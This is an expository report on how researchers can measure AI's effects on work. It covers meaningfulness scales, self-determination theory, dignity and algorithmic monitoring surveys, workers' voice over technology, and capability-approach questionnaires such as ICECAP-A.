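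Researchers who reviewed later tests of the model found support for the five features but none for multiplying them. It is better to publish the five averages separately, especially when studying AI, which can improve one feature while damaging another. *The impacts of Generative AI on the meaningfulness of creative work* (2026) argues that AI might let an artist or designer take a project from start to finish alone but also isolate them from colleagues, and that such effects can reinforce or compensate for one another.

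Hackman and Oldham advise against using their survey on one person's job and recommend averaging at least five people who do the same work. They also warn that people can easily fake their answers, so anonymity is important. Staff who suspect that management will use the results to choose which jobs to automate have a reason to exaggerate how varied and significant their work is. Anyone planning to use the questionnaire should also look at the 1987 revision by Idaszak and Drasgow, described in *Job Diagnostic Survey (JDS)*. They changed the original questions, which mixed several formats.

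Ratings also depend on who gives them. When Hackman and Oldham asked about task significance, workers rated their jobs 5.55 on average, while their supervisors rated them 6.07 and outside observers 4.56. A manager's view of how much a job matters is therefore a poor substitute for the worker's.

### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

These questionnaires can show that meaning has fallen, but not why. One widely used explanation is Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which holds that people find an activity meaningful when it satisfies three basic psychological needs. Wandycz-Mejias and colleagues describe competence as the need to be effective at one's work and relatedness as the need to feel connected to others and respected by them. The third need, autonomy, has a broader meaning in the theory than in most surveys: people are autonomous when they endorse what they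 are doing and find it compatible with their values. A nurse who follows a strict hand-washing procedure because he believes in it is autonomous in this sense, although he has no say over the procedure.

Nikolova and Cnossen tested the theory with the European data. They measured autonomy with questions such as whether workers can choose their methods and speed. They measured competence with questions about skills, problem-solving and learning, and relatedness with questions about help and support from colleagues and the boss. They write that the three together explain about 60% of the variation in work meaningfulness.

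The full statistical model, which also includes pay, hours, occupation and country, explains 20.5% of the differences between workers. The three needs account for 60% of this 20.5%, or about 12% of all the differences. Most of the variation comes from things the model leaves out, which probably include personality, details of the job that the survey doesn't cover, and carelessness in answering.

Income and benefits together account for less than half a percent of the variation in meaningfulness that the study's model explains. Adding job insecurity, career prospects and working hours raises the share to only about 13%. Autonomy, competence and relatedness together account for about 4.6 times as much. Relatedness matters most. A relatedness score 10 points higher on a 100-point scale goes with 1.7 to 1.9 more points of meaningfulness, compared with about 1.3 for autonomy and 0.4 for competence.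 The competence questions fit together poorly (Cronbach's alpha is only 0.4), so the study may understate the importance of competence.

None of this shows that good relationships make work meaningful. People who find their work meaningful may be more pleasant colleagues, and a cheerful person may give high ratings on every question. Still, the result suggests that a study of AI could easily miss the effects of losing contact with colleagues. If a junior programmer asks a chatbot the questions she used to ask the person at the next desk, her autonomy and skill use may not change, but she has fewer reasons to talk to anyone. A survey should therefore ask how often workers get help from colleagues and how often they give it.

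### Why personal meaning and usefulness need separate questions

A mobile game designer might find the work absorbing but doubt that anyone needs it, while someone who packs vaccines all day might be sure the work is useful but get nothing else from it. AI can increase one of these two kinds of meaning and reduce the other, as it did for the grant writer.

Small differences in wording matter too. Nikolova and Cnossen cite an international survey study by Dur and van Lent, which found that about one in ten employees considered their job useless to society. The British figure that Susskind cites is almost 40%. The samples differ, but so do the questions, and "useful to society" is an easier test to pass than "a meaningful contribution to the world". A study that used one wording before a company adopted AI and the other afterwards could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of the wording.

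*Searching for the meaning of work* goes further in separating the parts of meaning. It gives each employee in a 2013 French national survey three scores, for social usefulness, for the capacity to develop through work, and for ethical coherence, which is roughly whether the work fits the person's values. Most other questionnaires don't cover ethical coherence, which AI could easily affect. For example, a claims handler may have to send refusals that an AI system has drafted and that she thinks are unfair.

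In Gans's model, the work stays as useful as ever but depends less on the worker. Even a good question about usefulness doesn't measure this loss. One extra question would cover it: "If I did my job badly, people would notice the difference."

### Asking what people would give up

People can easily agree that work is meaningful, so economists prefer to ask what they would give up for meaningful work. Jacobs (2026) did this in *What is Work For?*, using a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. The research organisation More in Common ran the survey with support from Google DeepMind, an AI developer. Jacobs works at both Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

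Jacobs built an index that sorts workers by what mainly attaches them to their job. A third are "intrinsic" and value purpose, learning or contributing to society. Another 26% are "transactional" and value pay and benefits, 23% value the community at work, and 17% value status and recognition. The proportions are similar across income levels and occupations.

Jacobs concludes that most people are attached to their work for non-monetary reasons, but this result depends partly on the categories. Three of the four are non-monetary, so assigning workers at random would put 75% in non-monetary categories, which is about the share Jacobs found. Each person also gets only one label, even though a nurse in the community group may care about pay almost as much as community.

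The guaranteed-income question is a better test. Jacobs asked people how large a guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their job, in steps of ten percentage points up to 120% of their current salary. Most would leave for their full salary, but 20% would stay even for 120%. The share who would stay was similar among low earners (21%) and high earners (22%).

The median intrinsic worker wanted 80% of their salary to give up their job, and the median transactional worker wanted 70%. After Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation, country and other differences, the average gap was only about two percentage points, or five to six when the calculation accounted for people who refused every offer. The index therefore only weakly predicts what people say they would do. Half of the workers who value their job for its own sake said they would give it up for 80% of their pay or less.

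The question measures more than the meaning of a job. A guaranteed income also offers security and free time, which people could spend on something more meaningful than their job. The groups with non-monetary motives were more likely to say that they would volunteer or do similar activities. Results also depend on the alternative offered. TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026) reports a poll of over 1,000 people in 60 countries, in which 52% preferred guaranteed jobs and 39% preferred a guaranteed income. People may want a job to be available to everyone and still be willing to leave their own.

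Researchers could better measure what AI does to a job by comparing versions of the job with and without it. They could ask the Basel translator whether she would accept 2%, 5% or 10% less pay to go back to translating from scratch. Her answer would put a price on the change itself, separate from what she thinks of work in general. The question is still hypothetical, though, and people tend to say they would give up more money than they actually would.

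### Fears about meaning

Opinion polls are often discussed alongside these surveys, but they measure what people expect AI to do to work. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a poll by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 62% of American adults expect most available jobs to become dull and unfulfilling because of AI, and that 65% agree that people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful.

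Neither figure measures whether work has become less meaningful. The 62% are making a forecast, mostly about other people's jobs. The 65% are agreeing with an "if" statement, which someone who expects AI to make work *more* meaningful could also accept. People who had used a chatbot in the previous week were only slightly less worried, at 61%. When the center asked whether AI would make it easier or harder for workers to flourish in five years' time, 30% of these users said easier, 30% said harder, and 33% expected both.

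The poll's one result about the present is that 70% of workers said paid work is extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose. This shows how much people have to lose, but to find out whether they are losing it, researchers need to ask the same people about their own jobs more than once.

### What the standard questions miss

Fixed questions can only detect changes that their designers thought of. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 employees for an hour each: eight in IT, eight in restaurants and bars, and eight doctors. Each described their current work and then imagined doing it with an AI system of their choice.

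The IT workers and doctors expected better working hours but a lower social standing, because other people would wrongly assume that AI did most of their work. The restaurant and bar staff expected no improvement in their hours but a higher standing, because working with AI would seem impressive. None of the ten statements in the Work and Meaning Inventory concerns how other people see one's work, nor does either of the European questions. Yet in Jacobs's survey 17% of workers valued their job mainly for recognition and prestige. In *The New Social Image* (2026), the same team has since had 50 people rate how a person who works with AI appears to themselves and to colleagues.

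Ghosh and colleagues summarise a study by Waardenburg of a company that had automated its simplest customer service requests. The staff then spent more of their time giving emotional support, which they found more meaningful. But the simple requests had given them a chance to catch their breath, and without those breaks the work became psychologically heavy. A meaningfulness scale alone would make the change look like a success.

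Researchers can draw survey questions from the 24 interviews but cannot tell from them how common these views are. The interviews took place between January and April 2024. The AI they discussed was imaginary, and only two of the eight restaurant and bar staff had tried ChatGPT. Six of the eight doctors worked in Asia and seven of the eight restaurant and bar staff in Europe, so apparent differences between occupations may be differences between regions. A sensible approach is to hold about a dozen interviews before a survey, write new questions from what people say, and end the survey with an open question for whatever the interviews missed.

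### Is meaning only what workers report?

All the instruments so far rely on workers' answers. Steger and colleagues, and Nikolova and Cnossen, define meaningful work as work that the worker experiences as meaningful. On this view, if the insurance employee who approves two hundred AI summaries a day finds his job meaningful, it is, and nobody else can correct him. This definition spares researchers from having to rank other people's jobs.

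Workers' answers about meaning and purpose depend on their expectations, just as satisfaction scores do. Nikolova and Cnossen found that, among workers with otherwise similar jobs, graduates scored 2.8 points lower on meaningfulness than people with only primary education. They suggest that workers in low-skilled jobs are good at finding purpose in tasks that look menial. Higher expectations among graduates could also explain the gap. Expectations will be a particular problem for long-term studies of AI. For example, translators who have only corrected machine drafts may not report any loss of meaning.

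Some philosophers think meaningful work must also have certain features, whatever the worker feels. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm emphasise achievement. Scripter (2024) explains in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that they judge an achievement by the value of the result, how far the person caused it, how much effort it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. They argue that automation weakens the first three and leaves "achievement gaps" where workers used to accomplish something. Anyone who accepts this should measure how difficult the remaining work is and how much of the result the worker produced. The task identity question covers part of this, and software records of how much workers change an AI draft could cover more.

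Scripter replies that a gap in one area does not prove an overall loss, because automation can also make new achievements possible. A grant writer who no longer drafts applications may now have time to organise the charity's first research conference. A study that lists only the tasks AI has taken over will always find a loss, so it should also record what people do with the time they gain. Scripter also doubts that every loss concerns achievement. Danaher and Nyholm describe an Amazon warehouse worker who must follow a route chosen by an algorithm. Scripter would call this a lack of autonomy, which existing survey questions already cover.

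On another view, meaning comes from skilled practices that are never finished, such as nursing, teaching or carpentry. A carpenter learns something from each chair about what a good chair is, and changes her standards accordingly. Completing a chair is meaningful because it is part of this longer activity. On the achievement view, she loses something when a machine cuts the joints, but on the practice view she may lose little if she still decides what counts as good work and keeps getting better at it. A carpenter who cuts every joint by hand to somebody else's template has less of a practice than she does.

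Researchers who take the practice view therefore need to ask about standards and learning. The British task discretion index already includes a question about influence over quality. Researchers could also ask workers whether something they learned in the past year has changed their idea of good work, and whether they expect to still be learning from the job in five years.

These views will often agree, and their disagreements are informative. If the insurance employee says his job is meaningful but has no difficult tasks, no influence over quality and nothing left to learn, overruling him would be presumptuous, but publishing only his meaningfulness score would also be a mistake. His employer could ask what he values about the job, which may be his colleagues, and make sure that the next piece of software does not take that away.

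## Measuring dignity, monitoring and workers' influence

Dignity is harder to measure than autonomy, skill use or meaning, partly because the word covers so much and partly because workers can't see everything that affects it. If the Basel insurer logs how long its translator spends on each sentence and never tells her, her answer to a question about dignity won't reflect the monitoring. Researchers can measure dignity better with survey questions on narrower topics, including respect, privacy, whether anyone gives her reasons for decisions, whether she can contest them, and whether a person judges her work.

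### Five parts of dignity

Each part needs its own question, and an employer's records can often confirm the answer.

| Part | Question for the worker | What records can add |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | Does your manager treat you with respect? | Very little, since few people file complaints |
| Privacy | Do you know what data software collects about your work? | A list of the data and of who can see it |
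| Reasons | When software affects your pay, hours or tasks, does anyone explain why? | Copies of the explanations |
| Contesting | If a decision about you were wrong, could you get it changed? | How many decisions staff challenged, and how many the employer reversed |
| Judgement by a person | Does someone who knows your work decide how it is rated? | How often managers change the software's rating |

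Suppose a parcel company's software cuts a driver's bonus because his route took too long, even though the delay was caused by a closed road. His manager is sympathetic, but she doesn't know how the software calculated the penalty and can't cancel it. The driver can truthfully answer that she treats him with respect. Only the questions about whether he is given reasons for the penalty and can contest it would reveal the problem.

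The records need interpretation too. If drivers challenge forty penalties in a year and the company reverses none, the software may be very accurate or the appeals may be a formality. Reading ten of the files would probably show which.

### The Workplace Dignity Scale and the single question on respect

Researchers can measure dignity at work with the Workplace Dignity Scale, a tested questionnaire of 18 statements. Lucas and Thomas (2018), in *Development and validation of the workplace dignity scale*, developed it from focus groups with 62 people, a panel of 11 experts and two surveys, of 401 and 542 people. Most of the statements describe good treatment, for instance that people at work speak to respondents respectfully, recognise their competence, talk to them as equals despite differences in status, and value them as human beings. Others describe indignity, such as being a second-class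 citizen at work or mattering less than a piece of equipment.

The scale scores dignity and indignity separately, which is sensible because a nurse may have considerate colleagues and a patient who insults her every week. *Validating the workplace dignity scale* repeated the test with 812 American workers, using a method published in advance. The answers within each score were highly consistent. The statistical model behind the scale fitted the data reasonably well but did not meet all the criteria the researchers had set.

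Most job quality surveys, including the large American Job Quality Study by Gallup and several partners, have room for only one question about respect. The Upjohn Institute's *Landmark study shows less than half of U.S. workers have a quality job* reports that 83% of employees agreed in 2025 that co-workers and customers treat them with respect. In the next wave, which Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) describes, one in four employees reported discrimination or unfair treatment. That is more than the 17% who did not agree in 2025, so unless a lot changed in a year, some people who feel respected by colleagues and customers are also treated unfairly, perhaps by a manager.

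The 18 statements give a much fuller picture than the single question, but both are mainly about how people behave, and neither would pick up the driver's lost bonus. A study of AI at work should therefore add the questions on privacy, reasons, contesting and judgement by a person, whichever measure of respect it uses.

### Counting algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, setting shifts, monitoring people or rating them. The software does not have to use AI. Surveys of employers and surveys of workers give very different estimates of how common algorithmic management is.

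Employers' figures are higher. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 tools, from software that allocates shifts to software that tracks location or penalises poor performance. The OECD reports that 90% of American firms had at least one of these tools, against an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of American managers said their firms had ten or more.

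Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (October 2026) has the newest figures from workers, drawn from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) summarises a separate survey that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2024 and 2025. The table shows results from both surveys beside the OECD's European results.

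| Survey | Monitoring | Assigning tasks or hours |
|---|---|---|
| OECD: managers in four European countries, about their firms | Any of seven tools: 67% | Any of four tools: 69% |
| Eurofound: EU employees, about themselves | Performance: 19% | Tasks: 18%; hours: 10% |
| Joint Research Centre: EU workers, about themselves | Working hours: 37%; cameras: 14% | Tasks: 21%; shifts: 24% |

Much of the gap between managers' and workers' figures comes from what the surveys count. If a firm of 100 people uses software to track its five drivers, the OECD survey counts the whole firm as an adopter, but only 5% of its staff would report monitoring. The OECD's definition also includes tools that only collect data about workers, and the OECD attributes its high rates to this breadth. The workers' figures are the better measure of how many people experience algorithmic management.

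The two surveys of workers also disagree. Eurofound found that software sets the hours of 10% of employees, while the Joint Research Centre found that 24% of workers receive their shifts automatically. The samples differ slightly, but the wording probably matters more, since an employee whose manager approves a computer-generated rota could answer yes or no. EPRS (2025), a study by the European Parliament's research service, also found that EU surveys measure algorithmic management inconsistently. The 14-point gap is larger than most changes a country would see in a year or two, so trends have to be measured with a single survey that keeps the same wording.

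Workers also don't always know whether they are monitored. In Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied*, based on the 2025 wave of the American study, 42% of employees said that their employer or clients use technology to monitor their performance, 40% said that they do not, and 17% were unsure. If all the unsure employees are monitored, the share who are monitored is 59%, and it could be higher if some of the 40% are wrong. The 17% is worth reporting separately because these employees lack basic information about their own privacy.

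The type of monitoring varies with the job. The Joint Research Centre found that employers in transport, mining and construction mostly track where people are, while those in finance and public administration track what people do on their computers. A questionnaire that mentions only keystrokes and screenshots would miss the satellite tracking of a lorry driver. Monitoring is heaviest among people who find work through online platforms. Three-quarters of the platform workers in Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* reported constant time tracking, and half reported screen monitoring.

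### When monitoring harms workers

Employees whose work is assigned, scheduled or monitored by software report more pressure than others, especially from the amount of work and the time they have for it. Eurofound found that monitoring had the clearest links with poor well-being. In strained jobs, where the demands exceed the support and freedom available to meet them, people whose performance was monitored by software were slightly more exhausted and had slightly more conflict between work and family than the strain alone would explain. Automated task assignment made no such difference, and automated scheduling seemed, if anything, to soften the effects of strain slightly.

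In a survey with a single yes-or-no question about algorithmic management, these results would average out to nearly zero. Eurofound's data also come from one point in time, so they can't show that monitoring causes exhaustion. Demanding targets could be a cause too, and call centres had those before they had software to enforce them.

Two employees whom Gallup interviewed would both say they are monitored, but they feel differently about it. An insurance administrator's supervisor can see all her emails and asks whether she needs help when a deadline is close. The administrator called this "a really good system of support". At a telecoms company, software records how hard technicians press the brake pedal and sends out a daily report. "Every little keystroke you make is micromanaged," one technician said. The administrator may even be monitored more, by volume of data. The difference is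 in who looks at the data and what they do next. A survey should therefore ask whether monitoring takes place and whether it has led to help, to a penalty, or to nothing the worker knows of.

EPRS found that most current tools assist managers instead of replacing them, but that the tools often make work more intense even with human oversight. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers who use these tools said it was unclear who is accountable when a decision is wrong, and 27% said they could not follow the software's logic. A manager who can't follow the logic can't give a worker the reasons for a decision, so these figures are a useful check on what workers say about whether they get reasons and can contest decisions.

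### Nikolova's experiment on safety supervision

*Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) tested whether people care if a human or an AI system watches over them for the same purpose. It used a vignette study, in which people read a short description of a situation and answer questions about it. Randomly chosen groups read different versions, so any difference in their answers beyond chance must come from the text.

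In October and November 2025, 2,172 Dutch adults read about a 40-year-old man on a factory assembly line. The plant follows the safety rules and the atmosphere is friendly, but the work is noisy, heavy and sometimes rushed. Respondents rated how satisfied he probably is, how meaningful and how socially useful he finds the job, and what he should earn. The factory then introduces a system that spots hazards and signs of tiredness and advises workers, for example to take a break. One group read that trained supervisors do this, another that an AI system does, and a third that both do. Everyone then rated the job again and also rated the system.

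The table shows how far the ratings in the two AI groups differed from those in the group with human supervisors only, in SD.

| Rating | AI only | AI and supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Meaningfulness | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Social usefulness | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Fair pay | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Respect for workers' dignity | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Respect for workers' privacy | −0.44 | −0.43 |
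| Effectiveness | −0.08 | +0.03 |

The effects on satisfaction, meaningfulness and social usefulness are small. Satisfaction ratings had an SD of about 1.1 points on the seven-point scale before the new system, so an effect of 0.15 SD is roughly a sixth of a point. The differences in effectiveness are small enough to be due to chance. Nikolova had expected human supervisors working alongside the AI to soften its effects, but the mixed system did nearly as badly as AI alone.

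Respondents who thought the job was worse did not think the worker deserved more money. This fits poorly with the theory of compensating differentials, which implies higher pay for worse conditions. Nikolova suggests that people may see pay as a reward for productivity, or may judge fair pay separately from the quality of the job.

The effects on dignity and privacy are about three to four times as large as the others. Nikolova had not planned this analysis in advance, which is usually a reason for caution, but the differences are more than seven times their standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the difference in size comes from the questions, because respondents rated dignity and privacy for the safety system alone but satisfaction for the whole job. Questions about a particular system will usually detect a change sooner than questions about the job, so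 a good survey includes both.

A bigger problem is that the three texts differ in more than the presence of AI. In the human version, supervisors walk around the factory and watch. In the other two, cameras film the factory floor and workers wear helmets with sensors. Respondents may have objected to the cameras and helmets, and might have objected just as much if a person had been watching the screens. This could also explain why adding supervisors did not help, since the mixed version has the cameras, the helmets and people walking around. A fourth group, reading about human supervisors who use the same cameras and helmets, would separate the effect of AI from the effect of the equipment.

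### What judgements of a described job can show

Vignette studies are good at isolating what people expect and what they consider acceptable. Expectations influence whether someone applies for a job and whether staff resist a new system. Nikolova cites earlier research in which answers to vignettes often matched people's real decisions. But decisions are easier to predict than feelings, and this study asked people to predict how someone else would feel about a job the respondents had never done. Just under half of them were in paid work, although their answers were similar to those of the rest.

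Respondents also seem to have judged the job as a whole rather than answering each question separately. The safety system does not change what the factory makes, yet they thought AI made the work less socially useful. Their ratings of meaningfulness and usefulness were closely correlated (0.82). The previous section's advice to ask about the two separately is more useful when people describe their own jobs than when they imagine someone else's.

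Real workers might react less strongly, because people get used to cameras. They might also react more strongly, because the text assured respondents that the company would use the data only for safety, and a worker who has seen a colleague disciplined may not believe that. The negative figures compare one new system with another, so they don't show that respondents thought AI made the job worse than before. Respondents might have seen both systems as improvements, and the human one as the bigger improvement.

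The finding that people considered the systems equally effective has a similar limit. All three texts described the same hazards and the same immediate advice, so respondents had little reason to rate them differently. If an AI system prevented more accidents in practice, workers might accept much that they would otherwise object to. To find out, researchers would have to follow factories that install such systems and ask the workers the same questions before and after.

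### Who has a say over new technology

Workers' influence over new tools is worth measuring alongside dignity, because workers who help choose a system can object to its worst features before anyone installs it. The American Job Quality Study measures how much influence employees have over the adoption of new technology and how much they think they and their co-workers should have. In 2025, Gallup found that 37% of employees said they had a lot (12%) or some (25%), while 71% thought they should have a lot (29%) or some (42%).

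Subtracting 37% from 71% gives 34 points, but Gallup reports that 55% of employees have less influence than they think they should. Both numbers are correct, and they differ because the subtraction misses people who have some influence and want a lot, since they are in both the 37% and the 71%. The 55% is the better measure because it is based on comparing each person's actual influence with the influence they think they should have.

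Thomas Kochan and colleagues at MIT Sloan developed this measure, the "voice gap", in a survey of nearly 4,000 adults. Later research that MIT Sloan describes found that people with larger gaps had lower job satisfaction and more burnout, even after adjustment for other aspects of job quality. Gaps are also more common among heavily monitored employees. In Gallup's data, 61% of employees who are monitored a lot wanted more influence over technology than they had, compared with 45% of those who aren't monitored.

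The gap between the influence workers have and the influence they think they should have is a flawed indicator over time, because it can shrink when workers lower their expectations. Suppose a survey scores influence from 0 (none) to 3 (a lot). A medical secretary has some say over her hospital's software (2) and thinks she should have a lot (3), so her gap is 1. The hospital then buys an AI system for writing up consultations without asking the secretaries, and ignores their complaints. Two years later she has a little say (1) and no longer expects more (1). Her gap is now 0, so the hospital's figures have improved even though she has less influence.

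The gap can also widen when workers' hopes rise. Hertel-Fernandez and Kochan (2026) found that workers with a union report larger gaps over new technology than those without one. Part of the reason is that they want more input, possibly because experience with a union has taught them to expect it. A company that started consulting its staff seriously might therefore see the gap widen in the first year.

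The remedy is to publish how much influence people have and how much they want, as well as the gap between the two. Surveying the same people again also helps. More than 11,000 respondents took part in the American study in both 2025 and 2026, so researchers can check whether a person's gap closed because they gained influence or lowered their expectations.

Answers to questions about events depend less on respondents' hopes. A survey could ask whether the employer consulted staff before introducing its most recent system, and whether anything about the system changed as a result. The second question is necessary because employers can consult staff without acting on what they hear. Managers in the OECD survey said that almost two-thirds of firms consult workers or their representatives about algorithmic management, while 37% of American employees feel they have a say, though the two surveys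 cover different countries and technologies.

Written agreements are another source. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, used a national survey to ask workers whether their union contracts include rules on these systems. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026), which published the results, points to a substantial gap between the workplaces where the technology is probably most common and those where unions bargain over it. The contracts themselves would be a better source than workers' memories of them. Researchers could read a sample each year and record whether the employer must announce a new system in advance, whether it may use the data to discipline people, and whether a worker can appeal to a person.

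## Measuring what workers are free to do

A driver who can appeal against a penalty is better off than one who cannot, even in a year when neither appeals. Most indicators miss this difference because they measure what workers do and how they feel, and an unused right may affect neither. Researchers who want to measure it often use the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen began developing around 1980 and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum extended. Sen and Nussbaum judge how well people's lives are going by what those people have a real opportunity to do and be.

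### Resources, conversion factors, capabilities and functionings

A social worker's new software can illustrate the basic terms of the capability approach. The software records her visits to families and drafts the case notes, which she used to type in the evening. It is a resource, something she can use, like money or a car. A functioning is something she actually does or is, such as spending an extra hour a day with families or being home for dinner. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, whether or not she takes it.

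Conversion factors are the circumstances that affect what she can do with the resource. They can be personal, such as an accent that the software transcribes badly, social, such as a manager who fills the hour she saves with extra cases, or environmental, such as villages with no mobile signal. A colleague with the same software but a different manager and a city district could gain far more from it. A council that reports only how many staff have a licence is therefore measuring resources rather than what staff can do with them.

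Sen calls the *combinations* of functionings a person could achieve her capability set. The social worker may be able to take a promotion or collect her children from school, but not both. Asking separately about promotion and family time would make her look freer than she is.

*Work and Wellbeing* (Suppa, 2019) describes a job as a bundle of characteristics, such as a contracted wage, repetitive tasks or a risk of injury. People turn these characteristics into functionings, the things they do and are, at different rates. The same twelve-hour shift is harder on a single parent than on a colleague who lives alone.

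### Two social workers with the same AI tool

Suppose Amina and Joel are social workers in neighbouring councils that both buy the note-taking software. Amina is allowed to switch it off, rewrite its drafts or ask the supplier to change the template. Joel has to use it on every visit and needs his manager's approval to change the section on risk. Last month each of them made 40 visits and filed 40 AI drafts almost unchanged, because the drafts were good.

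The software's records for Amina and Joel are identical, and so are their functionings, at least for the notes, but their capabilities differ. Sen's example of such a difference is a person who fasts and a person who starves. Both go hungry, but the person who fasts has the option to eat.

The difference between Amina and Joel has practical consequences too. When the software misreads a family's situation, Amina can write the notes herself that afternoon, while Joel has to wait for approval. When a mother doesn't want her conversation recorded, Amina can agree not to record it.

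Whether workers chose a change can also affect how we should interpret bad results. Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the distribution of capabilities in the UK workforce amidst technological change*, imagine an employee whose firm adopts new software for invoices. She is anxious about learning it, works longer hours and earns no more. By the usual measures, her job has got worse. But she may have wanted the software and accepted a few hard months in return for more interesting work later, or her employer may have forced it on her. Xia and colleagues plausibly expect people who chose such a change to cope with it better, but their survey did not test this.

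The task discretion index would capture part of the difference between Amina and Joel, because Joel has less influence over how he works. It would not measure what either of them could do if they disliked the job enough to leave.

### The case against relying on satisfaction

Joel may report satisfaction in a survey only because he has got used to the software. He might stop wanting to write his own notes because he knows he can't. Philosophers and economists call such adjusted wishes adaptive preferences, and Sen does not treat satisfaction as conclusive because of them.

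There is some evidence that this happens at work. In *Bad jobs*, Thomas Stephens, a social policy researcher at the London School of Economics, cites studies that found high job satisfaction among cleaners, part-time workers and women, groups whose jobs are often worse by objective measures. Stephens also reports new evidence of adaptive preferences among British workers in low-quality jobs. The issue has affected policy, because industry groups in Britain have defended online platform work by pointing out that the workers are satisfied.

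But workers in bad jobs may report high satisfaction without having adapted to them. People who hate cleaning leave it, so those who stay mind it least. A part-time worker may care more about her hours than about the features a researcher thinks important.

Economists who study well-being add that people do not adapt to everything. Suppa cites a series of studies, from the 1990s onwards, on how unemployment lowers life satisfaction. If people simply got used to their circumstances, satisfaction scores would not show that loss so clearly. These economists also distrust anyone who tells a contented worker that she is wrong about her own life. Their last point, that capability questionnaires also rely on what people say, is the most awkward for the capability approach. A worker who has given up on promotion may report that she has all the opportunities she wants.

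The disagreement is about whether a satisfied worker would still be satisfied if she had known something better. Researchers could find out by surveying people who change jobs. If Joel takes a job at Amina's council, uses the same software on the same terms as her for a year, and then rates his old job much lower than he did at the time, he had probably adapted to it. He may remember the old job unfairly, so it would help to survey many people moving in both directions. Until somebody does this, it makes sense to ask workers about both satisfaction and opportunities, and to look closely at those who report high satisfaction but few opportunities.

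### ICECAP-A: five questions about life in general

The ICECAP-A is a short capability questionnaire for adults that health economists developed in Britain to judge whether policies are worth their cost. They interviewed members of the public about what matters in life and condensed what they heard into five items, each with four possible answers.

| Item | The highest of the four answers | How AI at work might affect it |
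|---|---|---|
| Stability | "I am able to feel settled and secure in all areas of my life" | Fear of losing the job |
| Attachment | "I can have a lot of love, friendship and support" | Less contact with colleagues, or more time at home |
| Autonomy | "I am able to be completely independent" | Close monitoring, or less reliance on others' help |
| Achievement | "I can achieve and progress in all aspects of my life" | Lost or new chances to develop |
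| Enjoyment | "I can have a lot of enjoyment and pleasure" | Duller or more interesting days |

"Autonomy" here means independence in life, not a worker's say over tasks, methods and standards. A retired person can score highly on it.

The lowest answer to each item describes having none of the thing in question. A person's score is the sum of five values, one for each answer, and runs from about 0 (no capability) to 1 (full capability). To calculate the values, researchers showed a sample of the British public descriptions of lives, each made up of one answer from every item, and asked them to pick the best and worst feature.

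The steps between answers can therefore differ in size. Suppose the four answers on stability were worth 0, 0.10, 0.19 and 0.22. Moving from feeling secure in "a few" areas to "many" would add 0.09, but moving from "many" to "all" would add only 0.03. The values are also the same for everybody, so independence counts no more for a worker who cares about it above everything else.

### What the British survey found about technology

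Xia and colleagues analysed ICECAP-A answers from 5,368 British employees for the Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation in London. The survey ran in May and June 2023 among members of a commercial online panel. The average score was 0.772, with a standard deviation of 0.174.

Managers and directors averaged 0.818, about 0.6 SD above people in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers, who averaged 0.714. The questions are about life in general, and the gap between married people (0.805) and single people (0.713) was almost as large, at about 0.5 SD. If Joel's score fell after the software arrived, the cause might be the software or something outside work, such as a divorce.

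Respondents also reported how often they used four types of technology at work. Xia and colleagues compared people who used each type at least sometimes with people who did not, adjusting for age, occupation, industry and other differences. The results are odds ratios for choosing one of the top two answers to an item. A dash means Xia and colleagues reported no significant association.

| Technology | Stability | Attachment | Autonomy | Achievement | Enjoyment |
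|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, phones and other digital devices | – | – | 1.42 | – | – |
| Wearables and sensors | 1.28 | – | 0.77 | 1.37 | – |
| AI software | – | – | – | – | – |
| Robots and automated equipment | – | – | – | – | – |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If 75% of people who don't use wearables chose one of the top two answers on autonomy, their odds of doing so would be 3 to 1. With an odds ratio of 0.77, the odds for people who use wearables would be 3 × 0.77, or 2.31 to 1, which is about 70%. In this example, using wearables is associated with about five fewer people in a hundred choosing those answers.

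Xia and colleagues suggest that employers often use wearables in ways that make people feel controlled, but that the same devices can seem a sign of a modern company with good prospects. That would explain why users felt less independent but more secure and more able to progress. However, the wearables category includes security cameras and the cards that open office doors, as well as smart glasses and satellite trackers. People who work in buildings with door cards probably differ from those who don't in ways that have little to do with wearing a sensor.

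The lack of an association for AI software is weak evidence about the AI people use now. The survey predates most workplace use of generative AI, and its examples of AI software included self-checkouts and touchscreen ordering, so a supermarket assistant and a data scientist could both have counted as AI users.

Xia and colleagues then looked at whether the usual gaps between groups were different among users of each technology, and several were. Older employees generally scored higher than younger ones, but the gap was smaller among users of AI software. Among AI users, Asian employees were further behind white employees, people with access to a union or staff forum were further ahead of those without, and people who thought their employer put staff first were further ahead of those who didn't.

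Gaps between managers and elementary workers were smaller among users of the newer technologies, and the Institute for the Future of Work's *The Pissarides Review into the Future of Work and Wellbeing* (2025) suggests that technology may be a levelling force. But the gap would also shrink if managers who use AI were worse off than other managers and nobody else gained. Some groups were small, and with dozens of comparisons for each technology, a few significant results will arise by chance. The finding on gender looks particularly fragile. Among AI users, Xia and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women, but a model of the whole sample implied that men had an advantage in the presence of AI.

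The link with good employers may also come partly from cheerful people who give high marks to everything.

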